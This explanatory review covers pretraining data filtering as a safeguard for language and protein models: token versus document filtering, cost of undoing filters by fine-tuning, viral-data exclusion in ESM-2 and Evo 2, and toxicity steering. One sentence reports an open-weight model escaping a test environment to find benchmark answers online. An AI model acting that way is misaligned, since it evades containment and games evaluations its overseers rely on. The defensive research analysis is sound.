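Subtracting the guesses is reasonable, but the unfiltered model knew so few of the answers that the filter had little to remove. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, an accuracy of 33.7% means that it knew about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means that it knew about 8%. The filtered model got 29 fewer questions right per 1,000. Each accuracy also has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction after subtracting guesses could be from about 25% to 41%. The effect is probably real, but it is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model that knows most of the answers.

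The filter caused no significant loss on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. An overly aggressive filter reduced performance in chemistry and biology first, because they are closest to the dangerous material it targets. A hospital would notice this loss sooner than most customers, since its questions are about those subjects.

The two studies aren't comparable, so their results don't show that the keyword filter worked better than Anthropic's classifier. Chen and colleagues covered a wider range of weapons and don't give the size of their models or the share of documents they removed. They also measured ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, which a model can raise with tricks like choosing the longest answer. Filtering doesn't remove those tricks, so the test may understate how much knowledge their filter removed.

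### What changes if the filter removes words instead of documents?

Dangerous material often appears in short passages inside harmless documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the passage or discard the whole document. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French although its developers had kept only English documents, because some of those documents quoted a few words of French.

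*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a finer filter that removes individual tokens. Its models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping biology and everything else. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages.

The researchers first labeled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal state into features that people can describe, such as references to health. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one, so the label could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a classifier that needed less compute on these labels and ran it on the full dataset.

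The experiments compared two ways of removing medical tokens. With loss masking, the model can still read a medical token as context, but training never rewards it for predicting that token. Full removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Full removal had the larger effect on medical ability.

At the same level of medical ability, models trained on data filtered by token were better at biology than models trained on data filtered by document. This held at thresholds that removed between 3% and half of all tokens. The largest models still lost a little ability in biology, but none in other sciences or the humanities.

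For each filtered model, Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. With full removal, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models got larger. If that trend continued, a model trained with full removal would need more than 7,000 times as much compute to catch up with the unfiltered one.

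The exact figure of 7,000 deserves less weight than the direction of the trend. The models' compute spanned only about two orders of magnitude, and 7,000 is nearly four, so the estimate extrapolates the trend to models smaller than any the researchers trained. Predicting medical text is also only a proxy for usefulness. But other tests also showed a large loss. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. On everyday health questions, the models with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

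Finer filtering can work with imperfect labels, but when the researchers deliberately flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A poor classifier can still work if the developer sets a very low threshold, because it then catches nearly all the medical text and leaves at least some of everything else. A large enough model can learn the retain domain from what is left. However, this approach worsens performance across the board, which a developer who has already spent heavily on training may not accept.

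### How much training restores the missing knowledge?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of training, or fewer, can consistently undo methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model. Filtering ought to have its greatest advantage over those methods in open-weight models.

The researchers trained their filtered models on text from the forget domain for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models still had less knowledge of that domain than the original unfiltered model. They estimate that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to such training as the best existing safeguards. When they trained the models on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' knowledge of the forget domain didn't change. A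 hospital that fine-tuned a model protected only by circuit breakers could therefore remove the protection by accident.

Still, 10,000 steps is a small amount of training in absolute terms. It used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the models' original training and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. The result also doesn't show what would happen after 50,000 steps.

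The researchers think getting the text would be the harder part for an attacker. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create, and they are only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to collect. But the researchers say that nobody knows how the effort of assembling such a dataset relates to the damage it would do. An attacker who already has good documents may also need the model less.

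Rathi and Radford give a less encouraging estimate for document filtering. They measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back level with the unfiltered one, using whichever training settings restored it fastest. For comparison, they took an unfiltered model and applied unlearning, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the forget domain. For the largest models, the amounts of text needed were:

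| Safeguard | Text needed to restore medical ability, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by full removal | 13 |

Document filtering was only one and a half times as hard to undo as unlearning in this test, while the other study's figure was more than ten times. The studies differ in the knowledge they try to remove, the size of the models and the safeguard they compare with filtering. They also differ in what they measure: one measures how much of the ability a fixed amount of training restores, and the other measures how much training it takes to restore the ability completely. I would not rely on either multiple for a new model, but both studies found that filtering resisted further training better than the safeguard it was compared with.

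Scale affects tamper resistance differently from initial ability. As models got larger, restoring the dangerous ability to filtered models took a smaller share of their pretraining compute. The tamper resistance from unlearning fell faster with scale, so filtering's relative advantage grew.

### What if someone supplies the missing text?

Filtering limits the knowledge a model stores but has little effect on its ability to use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with Claude's help, each based on the abstract of a biology paper from the forget domain. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. A user who supplies the right paper, or a search tool that retrieves it, could therefore provide much of the missing knowledge without any training.

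Circuit breakers helped here because they made the model worse at using dangerous text, even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining them with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. But no combination withstood an attack in which the researchers both trained the model on the forget domain and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search returns, since a person could run the same search. This is true of a single fact in a single abstract, but it is less convincing for an agent that can find 50 papers, identify where their findings conflict and explain the result to a beginner. Agents already search for information they lack. In August 2026, an open-weight model called Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases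 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Filtering pretraining data still makes misuse harder when a developer runs the model on its own computers and can watch for dangerous searches and block the answers. If the monitoring misses one question, an unfiltered model could answer it from memory, but a filtered model might need a long series of searches, and the monitoring would have to miss those too. Filtering would be redundant only if every failure of monitoring let the model look up all the knowledge it lacked. With open-weight models, filtering can't be redundant in this way, because nobody monitors a model that runs on someone else's computer.

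A filtered model's ability to read text that was removed from its training data can even be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted scientists a filtered model and a database of sensitive papers, and keep the database from everyone else. Rathi and Radford propose releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. The developer wouldn't have to train the second model from scratch, since it could add the missing material to the first.

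Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The company has also worked on confining sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the weights. A single training run could then produce models with and without that knowledge, but the full model would learn the dangerous material first.

### What happened when a developer filtered a leading open model?

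Companies rarely publish enough about their filters to show whether the filters worked. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, especially about biosecurity, from the pretraining data of an open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that several other developers had mentioned similar efforts, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

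When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* described the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, over 1,500 times as many as the largest model in the token-filtering study.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as the training after pretraining grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. It removed the security material from both stages before the release and kept the general coding tasks.

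It then tested the models on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this took away fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the extra training had added to its score. The model seems to have gained most of its new hacking ability by getting better at programming in general. Finding a flaw takes much the same understanding of code as fixing one, so a developer can't remove the first skill without affecting the second.

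Kimi K3 isn't a direct test of pretraining filtering, because Moonshot started from a model that had already finished pretraining. The model may have learned a good deal about security during pretraining, and later training on ordinary code could have made that knowledge more usable. A filter applied from the beginning might have worked better. The filter used in the later stages may also have missed some of the security material.

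According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability, and it says the model remains behind the best closed ones. On Moonshot's own test, the released model is also slightly weaker than DeepSeek's open model, while the unfiltered version would have been stronger. The filter therefore met Moonshot's goal, since the release gave attackers little they couldn't already download, but it clearly failed to remove the model's ability to hack, as the score of 81% shows.

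### Can a capable model work out what it never read?

People discovered every dangerous technique by starting from what was already known, and a model that reasons well could in principle do the same. If so, filtering would work on today's small research models but fail on the capable ones that people worry about most.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text out of pretraining became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. This is the best evidence against the concern that larger models, which learn more from each example, could make better use of whatever slips through the filter. An unfiltered model also benefits from greater size, and it has far more medical text to learn from.

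But the result measures the gap between the two models, while the danger depends on what the filtered model can do. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly. If some level of ability is enough to help build a weapon, a large enough filtered model could reach it. If the effective compute behind leading models grew tenfold each year, a 7,000-fold handicap would delay this by a little under four years, and a 30-fold one by about a year and a half. The delay could be longer if the handicap kept growing with scale.

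The trend may also reverse. Rathi and Radford say that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few more in the prompt. Their tests wouldn't reveal this in advance, because the tests measured how well small models predict text and answer fairly short questions. A model with 1.8 billion weights can't do the long chains of reasoning that the objection is about.

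If a model had to reason its way to the missing knowledge, it would probably write much of that reasoning down. Rathi and Radford argue that a monitor could catch this attempt more easily than an answer from memory. This helps a company that runs the model itself, but again doesn't help with open-weight models.

How much a model can infer probably depends on the subject. Some facts can only be learned by experiment. For example, doctors found the right weekly dose of methotrexate for arthritis by trying doses on patients, so a model that had never read about the drug might be unable to derive the dose even if it knew a great deal of biochemistry. Filtering should work best for such facts, and the filtering experiments in biology and medicine mostly tested them.

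Other abilities are combinations of skills that the developer wants to keep. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiments, networks learned the combined task far more easily once they had learned the simple ones. Removing every example of a dangerous combination may therefore achieve little if the model still learns the component skills, and hacking seems close to this case. The Kimi result supports the objection here, though it comes from a filter on later training.

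Research on small models doesn't settle whether filtering removes the dangerous ability, because making a biological or chemical weapon takes both facts and skills. The published results may also make filtering look more effective than it is. O'Brien has written that the positive results from his team and Anthropic are hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and he called for more public research. A useful test would train much larger models with and without filtering, give both time to reason, and evaluate them on practical tasks instead of multiple-choice questions.

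Until someone runs that test, I think it is safest to treat a filter as a delay of unknown length. Filtering is most useful for open-weight models and for facts that are hard to find elsewhere. A developer could try to lengthen the delay by also removing related science that a model might use to infer the missing facts. But the science related to nerve agents includes enzyme chemistry and how drugs act on nerves, and the hospital needs its model to understand both.

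## Are specialised biology models safer when risky data is left out?

Training a specialised biology model without viral data makes it worse at predicting viruses and barely affects its predictions for other proteins. But these models are small and the missing data is public. In the largest study so far, restoring the lost ability took less than $80 of computing. Whether leaving out viral data makes a model safer therefore depends mostly on who can get the model's weights and the data.

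### Why can a narrow model still be dangerous?

A protein model such as ESM-2 learns by filling in hidden amino acids in a chain. Genome models learn similarly from DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a genome model that learned by predicting the next letter in 9 trillion letters of DNA from every branch of life.

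Evolution has removed most sequences that don't work, so a model that learns which sequences are likely in nature also learns something about which ones would function, even though its training data has no labels for what any sequence does. Researchers can then judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities the model gives the original and changed sequences. If the changed sequence is much less likely, the mutation is probably harmful.

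A hospital's virology laboratory might use a specialised biology model to predict which mutations in a patient's HIV leave the virus working. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want the same kind of prediction.

A protein model can't plan, persuade anyone or write software, so the argument that narrow models can't escape control applies fully to it. It may still supply dangerous knowledge, because viruses are part of biology. Training only on biology doesn't remove this danger, so a developer who wants to remove it has to filter the biology data itself. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes researchers using genome models, including Evo 2, to design viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*. Such viruses don't infect people and could help treat bacterial infections, but the work shows that a model with no general abilities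 can help design a virus.

### What did developers leave out?

The developers of Evo 2 excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. They planned to share the model openly and did not want it to help people design viruses that cause human disease. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, the model produced only random DNA when prompted for the excluded viruses.

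ESM3-open, a protein model that can also generate new proteins, had a similar filter. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says that its developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what proteins do.

Developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary from the UK AI Security Institute.

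Other developers have kept viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viral genomes. Its developers judged the model low-risk partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* presents models trained on human pathogens and argues that they pose less risk than Evo because they analyse sequences and don't generate whole new ones. This limit reduces one danger, but a person can also misuse a model that only ranks mutations. Filtering by one developer also doesn't stop others from training models on the same public data.

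### How much does the filter remove?

To measure what a filter does, researchers need two models that differ only in the filtered data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models in a study involving the UK AI Security Institute. They used the design of ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and a dataset of about 49.5 million protein sequences. Each of their four filters removed everything that the narrower ones did:

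| What the filter removed | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 0.88% |
| All viruses and close lookalikes from other organisms | 4.8% |

The researchers trained all the models for the same number of steps. At the largest size, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters.

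They first measured each model's loss when it filled in hidden amino acids. Guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids would give a loss of about 3. They then compared the models' predictions about mutations with 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the same order as the measurements do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Finally, they tested how well the models predicted which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

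Removing all viruses had these effects on viral proteins:

| Weights | Change in loss | Change in rank correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, and the rank correlation by less than 0.01. At the largest size, the filter also lowered the accuracy of contact predictions on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points.

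The filter mattered more in larger models because the unfiltered ones had learned more about viruses. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered model's rank correlation by 0.196 on viral proteins and 0.232 on others. The filtered model's rose by 0.071 and 0.231, which is 36% of the unfiltered model's gain on viral proteins and 99% on others. The 36% is a rough estimate, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. Rathi and Radford saw the same widening gap when they filtered medical text.

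Full-length training would probably have widened the gap further. The original ESM-2 models trained for more than three times as many steps, and the filter's effect was still growing when Maiwald and colleagues stopped training. But they trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. ESM-2 is also fairly weak on viruses compared with other protein models, and nobody knows how a given change in rank correlation translates into a risk of harm.

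### What did the models learn about viruses from other proteins?

For this model and these tests, removing viral data barely affected performance on other proteins. This is partly because viral proteins made up less than 1% of the sequences. But even the widest filter, which removed nearly 5% of all sequences, left the loss on non-viral proteins almost unchanged.

Contact predictions for non-viral proteins even improved slightly when the training data excluded viruses, by 0.7 percentage points at 650 million weights and 0.6 at 3 billion. If the gain is real, it is a small case of negative transfer. But it may be chance, since the four filters changed the same score by between −0.57 and +0.73 points at 650 million weights.

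Training on non-viral proteins helped with viral ones more than the reverse. The filtered models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, and part of what they learned came from proteins in other organisms that resemble viral ones. At 8 million weights, removing these lookalikes as well as the viruses made no measurable difference. At 3 billion, it raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086, which is 1.5 times the increase from removing the viruses alone. Larger models therefore made better use of related data, as people fear capable language models will. Developers may need wider filters as models grow, and the wider filter had almost no downside here.

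Filtering did more harm to predictions of whether a viral protein still functions than to predictions of whether it stays folded. This is presumably because the physics of folding is the same in every organism, while the demands on viral proteins differ. The comparison is tentative because only six of the viral datasets measured stability.

Transfer between virus families was weak. In models with 650 million weights, the two narrower filters mainly hurt predictions for the families they removed and had little effect on predictions for the viruses that stayed in the data.

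Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the total rise in loss at the largest size, although they made up only 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed. The test set exaggerates this somewhat, because 18% of its viral sequences were from retroviruses. But the mutation tests show a similar pattern. The rank correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus datasets, compared with an average of about 0.07 on the other 25. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018.

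Maiwald and colleagues point out that the unfiltered model predicted retroviruses far better than any other family, so its performance on them had the furthest to fall. Filtering generally reduced performance more on families the model had predicted well, so the average fall of 0.124 is a poor guide to the effect on any particular virus. A developer who looked only at the average might think the filter had sufficiently weakened the model's predictions for influenza. The hospital's laboratory, which wanted to study HIV, would find that filtering had reduced performance most on that virus.

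### How cheaply can someone undo the filter?

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral families they had left out. At every model size, this returned the average loss and average rank correlation on viral proteins to the level of the unfiltered model. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, and they put the cost at $47 to $79.

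The extra training made the models slightly worse on other proteins. At 650 million weights, it raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, much less than the gap of about 0.4 that it closed on the most affected viruses. Recovery was uneven, and on one viral dataset the rank correlation stayed 0.136 below the unfiltered model's. Still, when the researchers later tuned both 3-billion-weight models on laboratory measurements, the models' average scores on viral proteins differed by only 0.001.

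Tuning the filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins restored some of its ability on viral tasks. On viral mutations, it closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before tuning, and on a separate set of viral tests it closed 33%. The same tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. Even so, a scientist who adapts a filtered model for ordinary work may partly undo the filter without meaning to.

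Recovery is cheap mainly because the models are small. At the same prices, training the largest one from scratch would cost roughly $19,000, so nobody would pay more than that to undo its filter. Recovery cost more for larger models, which learned faster during the extra training but had a bigger gap to close. For filling in amino acids, the cost also rose as a share of the original training cost, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell for text. A much larger protein model might therefore be considerably harder to restore.

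The sequences are also public, so the estimate leaves out the effort of finding them. *Deep Ignorance* expects collecting dangerous text to be the harder part of undoing its filter, but the difficulty of collecting data protects protein models much less.

Lack of skill is also an obstacle to misuse, though perhaps a shrinking one. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse an open model but doesn't block them. Adapting a model used to take time and expertise, but coding agents can now do some of that work.

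### What can the studies of Evo 2 show?

Two earlier studies tested whether further training could restore what Evo 2's filter had removed. Both used the 7-billion-parameter version and found some recovery. Neither had an Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data for comparison.

In October 2025, Wei, Che and colleagues introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that further training raised Evo 2's rank correlation on mutations in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164. The training took 29 hours of chip time, which would cost about $116 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume.

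Knowledge of some viruses also carried over to close relatives. After less than an hour of chip time, Evo 2 predicted sequences from a species missing from the added data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Transfer to more distant relatives was much weaker. In one virus family, perplexity on the missing group fell by about 20%, and in another it did not fall significantly. The filtered ESM-2 models also showed that knowledge of one kind of virus doesn't spread far.

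Wei and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could extract useful predictions from Evo 2's internal state without further training the model. For mutations, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.159, about the same as ESM-2, whose training data included viruses. For the deadliness of influenza strains in mice, the correlation was 0.46. They conclude that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

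That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The same kind of classifier also found some signal in a language model that had not been trained on DNA. Evo 2 did 53% better than that model on mutations and 77% better on influenza, so it clearly added some signal. But the added signal could come from general biology learned from other organisms, which filtering out viruses was not meant to remove.

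Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect humans. Its median perplexity on 12 others fell from 3.83 to 3.55, still close to the 4 expected from guessing at random among four nucleotides. On the 110 training viruses, the median was 2.16, so much of the apparent recovery was probably memorisation.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although it had never trained on that virus. Its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for an existing specialised tool. A second copy of Evo 2, trained for comparison on viruses that infect bacteria, did no better than guessing. This suggests that the improvement came from the human viruses and not simply from more training. However, the two copies' perplexity on unfamiliar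 viruses did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

Without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against, neither study could measure how much ability the filter removed or what share of it came back. A score of 0.164 on mutations would mean the filter was almost completely undone if an unfiltered version would have scored 0.17, but most of the protection would still be in place if it would have scored 0.4. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 as a stand-in, but it is a different kind of model and reads proteins instead of DNA. Later experiments on ESM-2 supply the missing comparison for protein models. Nobody has published one for Evo 2, so we don't know how much effort it would take to fully restore the lost ability.

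### Would restricting the data help?

If the filter is easy to undo because the sequences are public, governments could restrict access to the data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from each kind of data:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
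|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Only for users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Only for approved uses |
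| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Only after advance screening |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments. They would send their code to the data and receive only results that had passed a check, as researchers in England already do with some health records. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind both private and publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. The restrictions would not apply to a virus causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing can then save lives.

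Developers currently have little guidance. Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, told Axios that some leading developers make their "best guess" about which viral data to leave out (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not affect the public sequences that restored the ESM-2 models for under $80. It could do more about future laboratory results that link mutations to traits such as how easily a virus spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need such results because these traits are hard to predict from genetic sequences alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If models can generalise this way, they write, the proposal's levels would need revision.

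The evidence from protein models supports part of this reasoning. The ESM-2 models became good at a virus family mainly by training on that family, so withholding its data should limit what they can learn about it. But they needed only sequences to make predictions about mutations. Restricting laboratory measurements while leaving new sequences open would therefore protect less than the proposal's supporters hope, at least for the modest abilities these tests measure.

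The main objection to leaving data out is that it could slow science. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large amounts of training data is impractical and more likely to hinder research. Supporters of controls mostly accept this. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes limits on only a narrow set of pathogen data, with regular reviews. But even narrow limits would need agreement between countries, since a single public copy of the data would defeat them.

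A developer could instead control access to the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes levels of access that depend on a tool's risk and on whether its users have a legitimate purpose. If the weights stay on the developer's computers, outsiders can't retrain the model without the developer's permission, so the effect of filtering could last much longer. The hospital could still use such a model, and an approved laboratory could get a version trained on HIV. But scientists would lose much of their freedom to adapt and inspect the models. Rules written only for specialised tools also wouldn't cover general models, which Tu's test of Claude suggests can now outperform specialised ones at predicting protein sequences.

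## Does a model that never saw harmful material handle it worse?

Models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it, and in several experiments they were easier to push into harmful replies. Removing facts about a subject seems to cause fewer problems. Some models trained without medical words learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data. Developers can also keep harmful material and label or rewrite it, which has worked better than deletion in some tests on small models.

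Without any knowledge of poisoning, the hospital's model might miss the warning signs if someone asked how many of a relative's heart tablets would be dangerous and whether a blood test would detect them. It might also be unable to tell a doctor how to treat an overdose of those tablets.

### Do toxicity filters make toxicity harder to recognise?

Much of the evidence concerns toxic text, meaning text that is profane, insulting or threatening. Longpre and colleagues scored the documents in C4, a public collection of web pages, with an automatic toxicity detector. They removed every document above a chosen score and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the rest. The mildest of their five filters removed 2% of the text, and the strictest removed 39%.

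Models trained with strict filters wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity, even though the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of that task before testing it. The models that identified toxicity best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores.

The strictest filter also lowered scores on ordinary questions by an average of 2.7. Longpre and colleagues say the loss of data may explain this, but the opposite filter also removed some data, and it raised scores by 1.7. Another possible reason is that a lot of toxic text is well written, so a filter that removes profanity also removes a lot of good prose. In the Pile, the researchers' other dataset, books contained far more profanity than most sources and also scored highly for quality.

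A model may lose little of its ability to recognize harmful text if its developer has labelled examples. When Longpre and colleagues removed all the books from the Pile, the average score on four tests of toxicity identification fell only from 88.6 to 87.5. The loss might be larger for a model that has to judge text without such examples.

### Can toxic training data make a model less toxic?

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so a developer may care more about how well later adjustments work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining data makes a model easier to detoxify in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on roughly 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps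 of 5% up to 25% of the mix.

Their main adjustment was steering, which changes the model's internal state while it writes. The researchers found the direction in this state that best separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the state towards the harmless side. They did this in 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Steering too hard damages the model's writing, so they also measured its loss on ordinary text. The table shows toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and lower is better in every column.

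| Pretraining data and steering | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. With weak steering, it was less toxic on Toxigen than the clean model was with strong steering, and its writing quality dropped much less. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's.

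The advantage depends on the test. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the two models did about equally well when steering had raised their losses to similar levels (14.3 at a loss of 2.85, against 13.3 at 2.88). Results also varied across other adjustments. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model trained with 10% toxic data had a toxicity score of 37.6 on Toxigen, compared with 39.3 for the clean model. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, produced a larger gap (27.5 against 38.9).

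Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts computer-optimised to get harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with some toxic data and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts per model, this difference could be due to chance.

### Why might toxic data help?

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a network has to represent more features than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

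entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here, vᵢ is the direction for feature i, with a length of 1. A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. When toxicity is rare in the training data, the network may represent it in nearly the same direction as something unrelated. Steering away from toxicity then disturbs the unrelated feature too.

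The researchers tested this in a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. With more examples, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on each attention head of the language models to tell toxic from harmless text. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% toxic data. More heads in that model also had highly accurate classifiers, which matters because steering uses only the heads with the most accurate ones.

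This supports the idea that toxic data gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, but it doesn't show that the representation is less entangled. A classifier's accuracy measures how well a head separates toxic from harmless text, and is only weak evidence of what else changes when someone steers the model along that direction. Strong steering also raised the loss more in the model with toxic data than in the clean model, to 3.23 compared with 2.88. Steering along a less entangled direction might do less damage, although the same steering also removed far more toxicity.

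The method suits a developer who keeps control of the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data.

### Why did removing medical text make refusal easier?

Rathi and Radford found the opposite pattern when they filtered out a subject instead of a tone. They trained their largest models to give a one-sentence refusal to medical questions that people commonly search for online, and normal replies to ordinary instructions. They tested the models on new examples of both kinds and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

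The model trained with medical tokens fully removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse ordinary instructions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves medical tokens readable, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary instructions almost as often as medical questions.

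Rathi and Radford suggest that the refusal task is easy for a model that has never seen medical words, because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Judging toxicity is harder. An insult can consist entirely of words that also appear in harmless text, so the model has to learn which combinations are hurtful and why. This would explain why filtering helped in the medical case but hurt in the toxicity case. It also fits the weaker result for loss masking, since medical words were not new to that model. Document filtering may have made familiar and unfamiliar words harder to tell apart by leaving scattered medical words in documents about other subjects.

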